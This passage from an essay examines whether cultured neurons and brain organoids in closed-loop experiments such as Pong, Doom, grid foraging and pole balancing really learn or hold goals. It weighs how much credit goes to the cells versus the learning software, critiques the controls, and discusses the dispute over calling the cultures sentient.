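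A culture that passed both tests would have a much better claim to knowing its goal. It would know that a certain kind of activity brings X and that X is no longer worth having, but this knowledge would be about pulses. It wouldn't know that it was playing Pong, just as a rat can know that pressing a lever brings sugar without knowing that it is in an experiment.

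## How much of the learning is done by the cells

A culture can hardly have learned to pursue a goal if something else did the learning. In the Pong experiment, the encoder, decoder and feedback rule didn't learn, so any learning had to happen in the cells. In some newer experiments, the software learns too. The score then measures the cells and software together, so it can rise even if the cells only pass signals along.

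Someone can have a goal even if software does most of the learning needed to reach it. A paralysed person can steer a cursor using software that has learned to interpret their brain signals, but it's the person who wants the cursor to reach the right letter. A culture can't report a goal as that person can, so if the software around it does the learning needed to reach a goal, there is very little reason left to credit the goal to the cells.

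### Ways of dividing the credit

Suppose a culture sits between an encoder and a decoder that both learn, and the score doubles within an hour. An experimenter could find out what the cells contributed in several ways:

- Freeze the encoder and the decoder. If the score goes on rising, the cells have probably changed in a useful way. Freezing only one of the two leaves the other free to produce the improvement.
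- Replace the spikes with random numbers or zeros. If the score holds up, the software never needed the cells.
- Replace the culture with a fixed mapping, a program that responds to each pattern of pulses as the culture did at the start and never changes. If the software learns just as fast with this stand-in, the culture's plasticity made no difference.
- Let the software control the game directly. This shows whether the cells help or get in the way.

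Replacing the cells' signals with noise or silence is an easy test, but the results are easy to misread. If performance drops, that may show only that the cells carried information, just as cutting a telephone line stops a conversation that the line only carried. *Biomimetic Visual Information Spatiotemporal Encoding Method for In Vitro Biological Neural Networks* describes a decoder that learned to recognise images from a culture's responses. Its accuracy rose from 71 to 80 per cent over three rounds of stimulation, but stayed at about 10 per cent with blank chips, which is chance level for ten patterns. The cells therefore carried information about the images, but almost anything that responded differently to different pulses would have beaten a chip with no neurons.

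### The Doom demonstration

Smithsonian Magazine reported that in February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of roughly 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player walks through corridors and shoots enemies. The cells lived on a CL1, a device the company sells that keeps a culture alive on an electrode array. Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience of biological computing, got the game working in about a week, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*. The cells played poorly. In Futurism's *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom*, Kagan compares them to a beginner who has never seen a computer, though he says they show evidence of seeking out enemies.

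The documentation for DOOM Neuron, as the project is called, sets out the loop:

1. The game supplies the player's health and position, the positions of up to five enemies and, optionally, the picture on the screen.
2. The encoder, an artificial neural network, chooses a pulse rate between 4 and 40 a second and a current between 1 and 2.5 microamps for each of eight electrodes.
3. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts spikes in eight groups of electrodes, by default ten times a second. One group contains the stimulated electrodes. The other seven stand for moving in four directions, turning left or right, and attacking.
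4. The decoder turns the eight counts into a score for each of 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting, and the software picks one, favouring high scores.

A standard reinforcement-learning program trains both the encoder and the decoder. By default it updates them after every 2,048 steps, or about three and a half minutes of play, to make choices that led to kills, armour or survival more likely. The cells receive extra pulses after good events, such as a kill, and bad ones, such as taking damage. These pulses also depend partly on trained software, because they get stronger when the event differs from what the learning program predicted.

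In Pong, a person decided that an electrode would stand for "above". In Doom, the encoder set what the pulses stood for instead, by trying different pulses and repeating those that preceded reward.

### What the decoder can do without the cells

Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes a warning in Cole's notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head". A policy head is the part of a learning program that chooses the action. Cole was worried that the decoder would learn to play by itself and ignore the neurons. Buntz also quotes a comment in the code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". This comment describes the program on the device, not the cells. The program only passes pulses one way and spike counts the other.

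Some arithmetic shows how a decoder could take over. For each combination of actions j, a linear decoder calculates

s_j = b_j + w_j1 n₁ + w_j2 n₂ + … + w_j8 n₈

where the n's are the spike counts, the w's are weights that the program learns, and b_j is a constant called the bias. With a large enough bias, the decoder could turn and shoot all day whatever the neurons did. Cole set the bias to zero for the version in the video.

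Cole also built in ablation modes, which replace the spike counts with random numbers or zeros. The project's overview of DOOM Neuron reports that learning vanished in both modes and cites this as evidence that the cells do the learning. But with zeros, learning would vanish whether or not the cells had ever learned anything. If every n and every b is 0, every score is 0, and the software picks among the 54 combinations at random however long it trains.

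In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran the code without any neurons. The main test had 451 episodes from 15 random starting points. Scores could fall as low as −1,000, and Buntz counted any episode that scored above −600 as a breakthrough.

| Signal to the decoder | Episodes above −600 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random numbers | 7% | −330 |
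| Zeros | 8% | −380 |

Buntz concludes that the decoder isn't playing by itself, because it does worse without a structured signal, and adds that only a test on living neurons can show whether they are learning. That's fair, but the table also shows a limit of ablations. The runs with an intact signal did much better than the runs without one, even though neither used living cells, so a gap like this can't show that living cells have learned anything.

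Buntz doesn't say what produced the intact signal. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) used Cortical Labs' simulator for some of its controls, which supplied either random spikes or a recording of a culture's spontaneous activity. If Buntz's spikes came from the same simulator, they were probably unrelated to the game, and the decoder could only have learned a general preference for some actions. This would fit how the agent played, since it never killed anything in any mode, and Buntz notes that such programs often settle for staying alive by hiding in a corner. The results also varied so much with the starting point that 15 starting points are not many.

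### What the encoder can do with the cells

Cole's ablations targeted the decoder, but the encoder is the bigger worry. Suppose an enemy appears and the encoder happens to send pulses that make the "attack" group fire. The enemy dies, the program gets its reward, and the encoder becomes more likely to send those pulses the next time. With enough repetition, the encoder learns to play Doom by stimulating whichever neurons press the right button, even if the culture never changes. Silencing the spikes would still stop the learning, because the encoder's choices would no longer reach the game.

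Cognitive Wonderland's commentary similarly argues that the culture might be little more than a "crappy non-deterministic controller", because the program uses its eight outputs to make the cells press one of seven buttons.

DOOM Neuron's developers reply that the cells are not static, because earlier feedback changes how they respond to later pulses. They also say that they froze the encoder during testing and the reward still rose. This is the right kind of test, but the documentation gives no figures for the reward before and after, the number of episodes or cultures, or how much the reward varied without training. It also doesn't specify whether the developers froze the decoder too. If they didn't, the decoder could have produced the improvement by adjusting its weights to the spikes.

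There are no published figures for the software-only comparison either. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the learning algorithm running on its own. If "on its own" means that noise replaced the spikes, the algorithm had no working way to control the game. If it means that the algorithm controlled the game directly, the cells did help. Cognitive Wonderland reports finding no sign that anyone had tried direct control, and suggests that the algorithm would have done better that way.

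Steve Furber, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, said that nobody fully understands how the neurons know what is expected of them, according to Futurism, but the neurons in this system may not need to know. Until Cole or Cortical Labs publishes the missing figures, the simplest account of the demonstration is that a program learned to play Doom, though not well, through a layer of living cells.

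### When only the readout learns

The division of labour is much clearer in a system built by researchers at Tohoku University and Future University Hakodate. According to Tohoku University's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations*, their cultures of rat cortical neurons produced sine waves, square waves and an approximation of the Lorenz attractor, a well-known chaotic path. In this method, called reservoir computing, the culture is the reservoir. It supplies a rich set of changing signals, and the learning algorithm adjusts only how the software combines them.

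If r₁(t), r₂(t) and so on are the smoothed activity at different electrodes, the output is

z(t) = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + …

The algorithm compares the output, z, with the wave the researchers want and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The system also sends the output back to the cells as stimulation about three times a second. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Wetware AI*, the weights on this feedback are fixed. The cells receive the wave the system produced, but no signal marking it as good or bad.

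The signals have to differ for this to work. If every neuron fires at the same moment, all the signals have the same shape, and no choice of weights can produce a different one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train living rat neurons to perform real-time AI computations* reports that ordinary cultures, with an average correlation of 0.45 between signals, failed to learn any of the target waves. The team then confined the cells to 128 tiny wells, each holding about 15 neurons and connected to others by narrow channels. This cut the correlation to 0.11 or 0.12, and the cultures could then produce the waves.

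The cells matter a great deal, and how they grow matters too. The stimulation also organises their activity, making it much more regular when the feedback is on. But the algorithm trains the weights, so the university's statement that living neurons "can be trained" is easy to misunderstand. When the researchers stopped adjusting the weights and let the system run by itself, the error rose in 99 per cent of trials. It would be odd to say that these cells had the goal of producing a sine wave, and the researchers don't say so.

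Experimenters can also train the decoder first and then freeze it, so that any later improvement would have to come from the cells. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, did this with a CL1 used to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They trained a decoder on a culture's responses, froze it, and then gave the culture feedback modelled on the Pong experiment, with fast pulses after correct answers and slow ones after mistakes.

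With the best encoding method, accuracy rose from 91.9 to 95.6 per cent. With the other four combinations of encoder and decoder, accuracy fell, in one case from 85.9 to 62.1 per cent (guessing would give 50). A living network keeps changing, and most changes presumably make a frozen decoder less accurate. All the sessions used a single culture, and the 95.6 per cent is the best of 55 sessions, so the small rise is weak evidence that feedback taught the cells anything.

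### Fixed software and 26 cultures

Zhou and colleagues, of Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, kept all the software fixed during each trial and ran a much larger experiment, using 26 cultures of human neurons and about 4,000 hours of a simple game. In the game, an agent on a six-by-six grid has to find food by following its smell. At each step it can go forward, turn left or turn right.

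The encoder signals only whether the smell is strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind, by changing the pulse rate at all the input electrodes together. With a range of 4 to 60 pulses a second, for example, "left" is 4, "ahead" is 32 and "right or behind" is 60. The decoder compares the activity in three other regions with their resting levels and selects the action assigned to the most active one. In the later trials, these regions were equally far from the input, so the culture had to respond to different pulse rates by becoming most active in different regions, which a simple relay of pulses wouldn't do.

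The culture receives feedback after every step, based on a score. Reaching food scores 2, hitting a wall scores −0.2, and any other move scores the change in the strength of the smell. If the score is positive, the culture receives five short bursts at 100 pulses a second. Otherwise, it receives random pulses. Either way, the feedback lasts twice as long as the step.

Under this rule, turning on the spot presumably brings random pulses even if it was the right turn, because the smell depends only on the distance to the food and so doesn't change. Only moving forward can bring regular pulses.

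The team measured learning by how often the culture's action matched the direction of the smell, which would happen 33 per cent of the time by chance. They sorted the results by score and looked at how the match rate changed over five episodes of 30 steps each.

| Results | Episode 1 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Best 1%, decoded with left and right swapped | 33% | 41% |
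| Best 1%, average of five wrong decodings | 32% | 29% |
| Chips without cells | 7% | 9% |

The chips without cells make a poor comparison, since even random choices would score 33 per cent. In a more useful comparison, the team replayed the recordings of the best results but assigned the three regions to different actions. On average the improvement disappeared, so a particular link between pulse rate and place had improved. However, swapping only left and right kept about two-thirds of the upward trend. This means the cultures mostly got better at choosing when to go forward, as one would expect if the feedback never rewarded a turn.

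All or nearly all of the change in behaviour came from the cells. Zhou and colleagues conclude that all of it did, but a small part could come from the software, which measures the resting activity again and rescales the counts before each episode.

Even if the cells changed, they may not have learned from feedback. If the cultures' responses drift at random, some will drift towards the right mapping and score well, while others will drift away from it and score badly. Sorting the cultures by score would produce a rise in the top group and a fall in the bottom group, as in the table. Zhou and colleagues take the fall in the worst group as a sign that the cells adapted in ways that didn't serve the task, but random drift would also explain it.

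Replaying the best recordings with the wrong decoding can't rule out that the rise came from how the recordings were sorted, because the team had picked them for doing well with the right decoding. A fairer test would pick the best 1 per cent separately for each wrong decoding. If those improved as steeply, the rise would be an effect of the sorting. A group of cultures that played without feedback would be an even better control, but the experiment didn't include one.

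### How the team chose the twelve settings

The search covered six settings: the lowest and highest rates of the stimulation pulses, their current, their width, and two numbers that set the speed of the game. Each setting had three or four possible values, which gave 1,296 combinations.

In the first stage, 16 cultures tried the combinations for 30 steps at a time. The team tested each combination on several cultures and combined the scores. They counted a result as a top performance if it beat 99 per cent of the scores from simulated random spikes. That isn't a demanding standard for a search this size, because if all 1,296 combinations were useless, about 13 should still pass by luck.

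The second stage was a better test. The team narrowed the list to 64 combinations and tried each one four times on ten other cultures. These contained only cortical cells, whereas the earlier cultures had included cells from the hippocampus, and the team had moved the input electrodes to the centre of the chip. Zhou and colleagues report that the learning carried over, which shouldn't have happened if the first stage had only picked out lucky scores or the quirks of certain cultures.

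From the 64 settings they chose the 12 that consistently beat the controls. These are every combination of three maximum rates, two pulse widths and two speeds, with everything else the same. The successful settings are similar to one another, which is reassuring because chance successes would probably be scattered across the 64. But the team used the second stage both to select the 12 and to score them, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. Testing the 12 on a third set of cultures would show by how much. The team also left only two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes, and they accept that the effects of one setting could have carried over into the next.

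### Cells against a software learner

Zhou and colleagues compared their best results with two alternatives. One was a recording of a culture's spontaneous activity, which doesn't respond to the game. The living cultures scored 3.6 times as much as the recording in a single episode of 150 steps, and 5.6 times as much when the 150 steps were split into five episodes with rests between them. These ratios don't separate learning from simple responsiveness, because a culture with a fixed and slightly useful reflex would also beat a recording.

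The other was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. It had the same 150 interactions, and the team tried about 9,500 settings to find the ones that worked best. The cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the single long episode and 1.25 times as much in the five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the score the cultures reached after five.

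These cultures did better with 150 steps than this DQN did, which is surprising because the team was generous in tuning the DQN. However, they compared the top few per cent of each side, which favours the side with more variable scores, and living cultures vary a lot.

The DQN is also an odd choice of comparison for such a small task. The smell has three possible values and there are three actions, so a program could keep its estimates in a table of nine numbers. A programmer could also write a decent three-line rule that needs no practice: go forward if the smell is ahead, turn left if it's on the left, and otherwise turn right. Zhou and colleagues left out tables and rules because these don't capture the complex learning dynamics of neural networks. That's a good reason not to use them as models of neurons, but they still belong in a comparison meant to show how hard the task is. If a program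 using a table learned the game in 50 steps, the cultures' lead over the DQN would be much less impressive.

A count of interactions also leaves out how long they take. At the speeds of the 12 chosen settings, a step with its feedback lasts 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 steps take a culture 15 to 30 minutes. A simulated player doesn't have to wait for cells to respond, and the team could give the DQN up to 1,000 episodes, after which it levelled off at about 75 per cent of the maximum score. Nobody knows where the cultures would level off, because their scores were still rising when the five episodes ended.

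## Whether the learned behaviour lasts and adjusts

Several of the views described so far expect, roughly, that a real goal will survive a break and that the system will find new ways to reach it when the old ones stop working. A rat that wants food, for example, still wants it after a nap, and if someone moves the lever, the rat looks for it and finds it. In the Pong experiment, practice carried over only weakly from one session to the next, and the task never changed. Steve Potter's group had tried changing the task years earlier, although first on simulated neurons.

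### A simulated network with swapped inputs

*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (Chao, Bakkum and Potter, 2008) describes a simulation of 1,000 neurons with 50,000 connections over a grid of 60 electrodes. Most of the neurons followed a timing rule for plasticity like the one Bi and Poo measured. The simulation let the team read the strength of every connection, which is impossible with an electrode array.

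The network steered a simulated animal, or "animat", around a circular field with a radius of 50 units. The researchers wanted it to stay within 5 units of the centre. Every five seconds, the loop ran as follows:

1. The encoder delivered three pulses in a sequence that stood for the quadrant the animat was in.
2. The decoder found the average location of the activity that followed the last pulse and turned it into a step.
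3. If the step led inwards, the network received weak background stimulation, about three pulses a second at random electrodes. The team used this to hold the connections steady.
4. If the step led outwards, the network received a training pattern, which was a pair of pulses at two electrodes with a fixed delay between them, repeated until the next step.

Nobody could know in advance which training pattern would help, so a program searched by trial and error. For each quadrant it had a pool of 660 patterns, which combined 60 possible second electrodes with 11 delays. It drew a pattern at random, then added a copy of it to the pool if the animat did better, or removed a copy if it did worse. The chance of drawing a pattern that helped ten times and never hurt would rise from 1 in 660 to about 1 in 61.

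The researchers calibrated the decoder so that the animat walked inwards from every quadrant. After ten minutes they swapped the pulses for two opposite quadrants, and the animat headed outwards from both. In 10 of 15 runs it relearned to stay near the centre, which took 89 minutes on average, or more than 1,000 steps.

Chao and colleagues then repeated the ten successful runs with one part of the system disabled or altered.

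| Version | Successful behaviour just after the swap | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.8% | 53.6% |
| No plasticity in the network | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Only one training pattern per quadrant | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Training pulses replayed from the successful run | 9.2% | 11.6% |

The training program achieved nothing without plasticity in the network, so the program alone did not produce the behaviour. In the replay, the network received the same training pulses in the same order, but they no longer depended on what the animat did, and the animat never recovered. This is close to the control that the Pong experiment lacked. The result in the first row is slightly inflated because the team repeated only the runs that had worked. But two-thirds of the original runs had worked, so bad luck can't explain ten failures out of ten.

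In some of the five original failures, the pulses for a swapped quadrant activated neurons clustered in one part of the network, so the average location of activity could hardly move. In others, the pulses for different quadrants activated many of the same neurons, so training one response spoiled another. When the team selected pulses that avoided both problems, all ten new runs succeeded.

The researchers also swapped the inputs back after the network had adapted. The network relearned the original arrangement, but with different connection strengths from those it started with. Reaching the same outcome in a different way is one of Nagel's marks of goal-directedness. However, the network relied on the program, which evaluated every step, determined when to intervene and kept the record of what had worked.

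### Living cultures and drift

Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008), in *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*, applied this approach to living cortical neurons. An adaptive program again selected the training pulses, and within tens of minutes the network reached patterns of activity the researchers had chosen beforehand. The aim was to move an animat in a set direction, which is simpler than finding the centre of a field from four sides. This may be why training took less time than in the simulation.

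The result is good evidence that a program can steer living tissue into a chosen state, but weaker evidence that the tissue had any goal, because the researchers could choose the state.

Two years earlier, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006) had found it hard to produce any lasting change in a culture. In *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, they tried to confirm reports that strong stimulation alters a culture for an hour or more. They recorded each culture for two hours before the stimulation as well as afterwards, so that they could compare the change from before to after the stimulation with the change between the two earlier hours, when they had done nothing that should alter the network.

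In 28 experiments, researchers sent strong volleys of pulses through several electrodes and looked for a change in the culture's bursts. Only one experiment showed a larger change than the culture produced by itself. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, one or two of the 28 should do so by chance. In that one experiment the bursts became rarer, whereas the earlier reports had found that they became more common.

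Another 52 experiments mapped how the whole array responded to a pulse at each electrode. After the stimulation, responses to particular electrodes seemed to rise or fall together, as another laboratory had reported. But similar changes appeared between the two hours before the stimulation. The team traced them to network-wide bursts. A pulse normally triggered 10 to 100 spikes, but one that set off a burst could trigger more than 500. A few extra bursts in one hour could therefore look like a lasting change in the network.

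Training did produce a small but statistically significant change when the team suppressed the bursts with steady stimulation spread over many electrodes. This agrees with a simulation by Chao and colleagues. An animat that already walked the right way kept doing so for an hour with background pulses, but began to stray after about ten minutes without them, even though the task had not changed. Spontaneous bursts may overwrite what the network has learned.

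Other experiments have been more encouraging. When le Feber and colleagues repeated Shahaf and Marom's training, it did change the connections. *Random Neuronal Networks show homeostatic regulation of global activity* reports persistent changes along particular paths in cultures followed for four hours after half an hour of training. So cultures can probably hold a change for longer than a game of Pong lasts. Keeping a useful change is harder, because the neurons that learned the game also take part in the spontaneous activity between games.

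### Organoids that balance a pole

The pole-balancing experiment by Robbins and colleagues follows the Potter group's plan with better equipment. The team first stimulated neurons in each mouse organoid one at a time to find out which neurons activated which others. They then picked two neurons to receive signals about the pole's angle and two to push the cart, favouring pairs with a strong direct connection. If the organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in its first 15-minute cycle, they picked different neurons. Another 5 to 12 neurons received only training pulses.

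The pole counted as fallen once it tilted more than 16 degrees. After a fall, the software sent training pulses only if recent attempts had gone worse than earlier ones. The pulses lasted about 300 milliseconds. In the adaptive condition, an algorithm selected two of the training neurons, and the pulses went to them 10 milliseconds apart.

The algorithm keeps a value for every pair and uses eligibility traces to divide credit among recent choices. Suppose it stimulates pair A after one attempt and pair B after the next, and the balancing time then rises by four seconds. Both pairs get credit, but B gets more because it was stimulated more recently. If the credit halves with each step back, B's value might rise by 4 points and A's by 2. If the time had fallen, both values would have fallen too. The algorithm then stimulates pairs with high values more often.

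The team counted a cycle as proficient if the best tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds. They took this threshold from the top 1 per cent of results by the best random controller they simulated. The preprint gives these results:

| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with the other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
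| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* reports the published figures of 46 per cent for continuous adaptive training, 4.4 per cent for random pulses and 2.3 per cent for none. The 46 per cent comes from separate experiments that used only adaptive training, so 22.8 per cent is a fairer comparison with the other two. That is still about five times the rate with random pulses and ten times the rate with none.

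The low figures, 4.4 per cent of 68 cycles and 2.3 per cent of 131, each represent only three successes, and all the cycles came from just 16 organoids. The random pulses went to five neurons at a time and the adaptive ones to two, so some of the adaptive pulses' advantage could come from using smaller patterns, whichever neurons they reached. Sending pulses to random pairs would have been a closer control, though pattern size probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

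Early in the cycle, one proficient organoid's pushes on the cart had no consistent relation to the pole's tilt. Later, the direction of the push depended on which way the pole was leaning. A general rise in activity wouldn't produce this change.

### Why the pole is a cleaner test than Pong

In Pong, the feedback arrived during play through the same electrodes that signalled the ball's position, so a burst of pulses after a hit could alter the next paddle movement just by exciting the cells.

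While an organoid balances the pole, the only stimulation it receives signals the pole's angle. The training pulses come between attempts and go to neurons that neither receive the angle signal nor control the cart. The pulses can improve the score only if their effect outlasts them and reaches the neurons that do the balancing.

The random condition is also useful because it delivers pulses at the same kind of moment, after a run of poor attempts. Performance that varies by chance usually improves after a bad spell, even without stimulation. This improvement could occur in every condition, so it can't explain why the adaptive pulses worked best.

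The separation doesn't show what changed in the tissue. Robbins and colleagues mention short-term facilitation, a temporary strengthening of synapses, as one possible mechanism alongside longer-lasting plasticity. A temporary effect could sustain an organoid's performance for the next few attempts and then fade.

### The algorithm as the holder of the goal

Because play and training are separate, it's easy to see how little of the task reaches the organoid. It receives an angle and, occasionally, a third of a second of extra pulses. The software stores the score and the record of which pairs have helped. Ash Robbins, who led the work, compares the algorithm to an "artificial coach" in the UC Santa Cruz announcement.

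A gardener training a pear tree against a wall may be a better comparison than a coach, because a coach usually works with an athlete who also wants to win, and whether the organoid wants anything is in dispute. The tree grows, but the gardener chooses the shape and keeps adjusting the ties. If the gardener decides on a fan instead of a row of horizontal branches, the tree will grow into that too.

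An experimenter could do the same to the organoid by reversing the score, so that shorter balancing times counted as better. The algorithm would then favour pulses that made the pole fall sooner. If the organoid's responses changed so that the pole did fall sooner, its earlier success would seem to have come from the algorithm's standard rather than from any standard in the tissue.

On the control view, there is a good case that the algorithm has the goal of improving performance, because it responds when performance drops and switches to other pulses when the current ones stop helping. Stimulating the same pair of neurons could help at one time and do harm at another. Chao and colleagues had similarly found that a single training pattern for each quadrant was never enough. A fixed list of good pulses would probably fail, so much of the search for new means takes place in the software.

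But the algorithm can't balance a pole. It does nothing during an attempt, while the organoid, the encoder and the decoder turn each tilt into a push. The system has two loops, a fast one that corrects the pole and a slow one that corrects the fast loop. The organoid is an essential part of the fast loop, which on the control view might have the kind of goal a thermostat has, here to keep the pole upright. The standard for getting better at this belongs to the slow loop and is in the computer.

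Organoids were proficient about twice as often when every cycle was adaptive (45.4 against 22.8 per cent), which may be another sign of this. If an organoid loses its gains during every rest, it shouldn't matter whether the previous cycle was adaptive. But the algorithm seems to have kept its estimates from one cycle to the next, so more adaptive cycles would have given it more training in choosing pulses. Alternatively, the later experiments may have used better organoids, or something useful may have lasted in the tissue. Robbins and colleagues did find that good cycles tended to cluster over several hours. Erasing the algorithm's estimates before each cycle would help to decide between these explanations. If the success rate then fell to about 23 per cent, most of the lasting improvement would have been in the software.

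### What the forgetting counts against

When the organoids rested for 45 minutes between cycles, their performance returned to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the senior researchers, suggests in the UC Santa Cruz announcement that lasting improvement may require organoids with several of the brain regions animals use for learning.

Forgetting doesn't rule out having a goal. Someone with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes and still want a cup of tea, get up to make one, and try another cupboard when the first is empty. They have a goal while they are doing this, even if they've forgotten it an hour later.

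Amnesia is a weaker comparison than it might seem, because people with amnesia usually lose something different from what the organoids lost. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient, got better over several days at tracing a star while looking in a mirror, although he couldn't remember having practised. He also still got hungry and thirsty. The organoids lost the skill they had learned, and nobody has found evidence of a want that remained afterwards.

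How the pursuit restarts after a break matters more here than how long the skill lasts. A thirsty person looks for a drink without being prompted. Organoids that played without training pulses were proficient in only 3 of 131 cycles, although they still received the pole's angle and a new attempt after each fall. The training algorithm got them improving again. This doesn't prove they had no goal, since people often want to get better at something and fail. But a goal that survived the rest should have some effect afterwards, and the cycles without training pulses show little sign of such an effect.

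So the forgetting is mainly evidence against memory. Some of it may even be caused by spontaneous activity during the breaks, which the work of Wagenaar and Chao suggests can overwrite what a network has learned. If so, an experimenter might preserve the skill by delivering weak background pulses during the rest. The experimenter could also check whether organoids relearn faster each time. Psychologists call this "savings", and it can reveal a memory that doesn't show in the first attempts after a break. The experimenter would again have to erase the algorithm's estimates first, because otherwise the software might be responsible for the faster relearning.

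### Adjusting to a changed task

The Pong and pole-balancing results show improvement on a fixed task. Robbins and colleagues varied the training pulses in their comparisons, but the task was always to keep the same pole upright. Balancing requires constant correction because the pole can start to fall either way. This correction counts as persistence in Nagel's sense, but a fixed response to tilt is enough to produce it.

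The clearest example of adjustment to a changed task comes from the Potter group's simulation, in which the animat recovered after its inputs were swapped. That experiment used no living cells, and a program had to supply the network's training patterns. Bakkum and colleagues' work with living cultures shows that training can bring real neurons to a chosen state, but not that the neurons can detect when an old response has stopped working and replace it.

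Intact animals are much better at keeping and adjusting what they learn. *Real-time closed-loop feedback system for mouse mesoscale cortical signal and movement control* describes mice that learned to control signals in their own cortex, using feedback from a computer. By the tenth session they succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. On day 11, the experimenters changed the rule for 17 of the mice. Performance dropped sharply, then climbed again over the following sessions. The mice kept the skill between sessions and replaced it when it stopped working, without a program choosing pulses to rewire them.

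This is less demanding than the devaluation test, because a mouse could also replace one habit with another once the old one is no longer rewarded. But neither the Pong cultures nor the pole-balancing organoids have shown even this.

A comparable test for an organoid would swap its two output neurons, like the swap of motor regions in Pong. The experimenter would have to switch off the algorithm first and complete the test within a single cycle, before the skill fades. If the balancing times recovered after the swap, the correction would have to come from the tissue.

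## Whether goals require feeling, and what follows morally

Even if a culture adjusted to swapped controls and stopped working to earn a burst of pulses that had lost its value, people would still disagree about whether it felt anything. Over the Pong cultures, the disagreement started with the study's title, which claims that the neurons "exhibit sentience".

### The argument over a word

In animal ethics, law and welfare, "sentience" means the capacity to have conscious experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024). Kagan and colleagues instead defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that does not require feeling.

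Thirty researchers objected in the journal that had published the study. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), and the other 28 commented on it and signed. The researchers defended the negative reaction among scientists as legitimate and challenged the study's main claim, that a single layer of cortical neurons can organise itself to show intelligent and sentient behaviour.

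The Pong team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had meant "sentience" in a modest sense, like the technical terms in the theory behind their experiment. In that theory, "surprise" means improbability and a "belief" is a probability distribution, and neither term implies that anyone feels startled or convinced. The team denied overselling the work and noted that "intelligence" has at least 71 published definitions. But they accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics listed, and proposed that papers like theirs include glossaries.

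Much of this dispute is about words, since the two sides could agree about every spike in the dish and still disagree about the paper's title. The critics have the better case, because "sentience" already affects how people think they may treat animals, whereas no law protects something because it can be surprised. Many people also see the title without ever seeing the definition. The preprint had the same title, but by the team's own account, only the peer-reviewed version clearly defined the term.

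Kagan has since co-authored a paper that uses "sentience" in its usual sense. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, defines sentience as the capacity to consciously experience positive and negative states. The group thinks that current brain organoids are very probably not complex enough to be sentient.

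The rest of the dispute is about evidence. *Playing Brains* quotes two conditions that the Pong team set for sentience in their sense. The system must learn how the outside world affects it and how it affects the outside world, and it must infer from its input when to behave in a particular way. The team summarizes this as the system's ability to predict how its actions will influence the environment. Claiming that ability is much stronger than claiming responsiveness, and a rising score doesn't establish it. If misses simply disrupt a network until it happens on a better arrangement, it can improve without predicting anything. So it's uncertain whether the cultures were sentient even by the modest definition.

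### Whether a goal has to be felt

One argument that goals require feeling starts from the claim that an outcome is a system's own goal only if it matters to the system whether the outcome happens. The outcome can matter to the system only if it is good or bad from the system's point of view, and only something that feels has a point of view. On this argument, a culture of neurons that feels nothing has no goal of its own, even if it plays a game well.

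According to this argument, it seems silly to say that a thermostat wants a warm room because, unlike the householder, the thermostat doesn't feel cold when the heating fails.

Consciousness alone is not enough for the argument, though. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* distinguishes bare sensory experiences from experiences such as pain and pleasure, which include an evaluation. A culture that had a faint experience with every pulse, but neither liked nor disliked any of them, would be conscious even though nothing mattered to it.

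The usual objection is that people have aims they don't feel. A driver deep in conversation keeps to the lane without noticing any wish to do so. According to *Playing Brains*, Kagan and colleagues defended their use of "sentience" by referring to studies of blindsight, in which sight guides movement without any experience of seeing. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but they can often point to objects there.

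These cases show that a goal needn't be felt at every moment, but they don't show that something that has never felt anything could have one. The patient and the driver both have plenty of feelings. The patient points because an experimenter asked and the patient wants to cooperate, and the driver wants to get home alive.

Simple organisms are better examples. Biologists call a bacterium goal-directed without first settling whether it feels hungry. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Michael Levin goes further and attributes goals to every layer of living things, from networks of molecules up to ecosystems. Food is literally good for the bacterium, whether or not it minds dying, because it dies without any. This holds even if a critic calls all the talk of goals metaphor.

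The weak step in the argument is from "good or bad for the system" to "felt by the system", because an outcome can be good for something that has no feelings. Feeling makes the outcome matter *to* the system, as a sore paw matters to a dog. If that is what someone means by wanting, then wanting requires feeling. The accounts of goals based on control, history and self-maintenance don't require feeling, so a culture might have a modest goal under any of them without wanting anything.

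### Reasons to doubt that cultures feel

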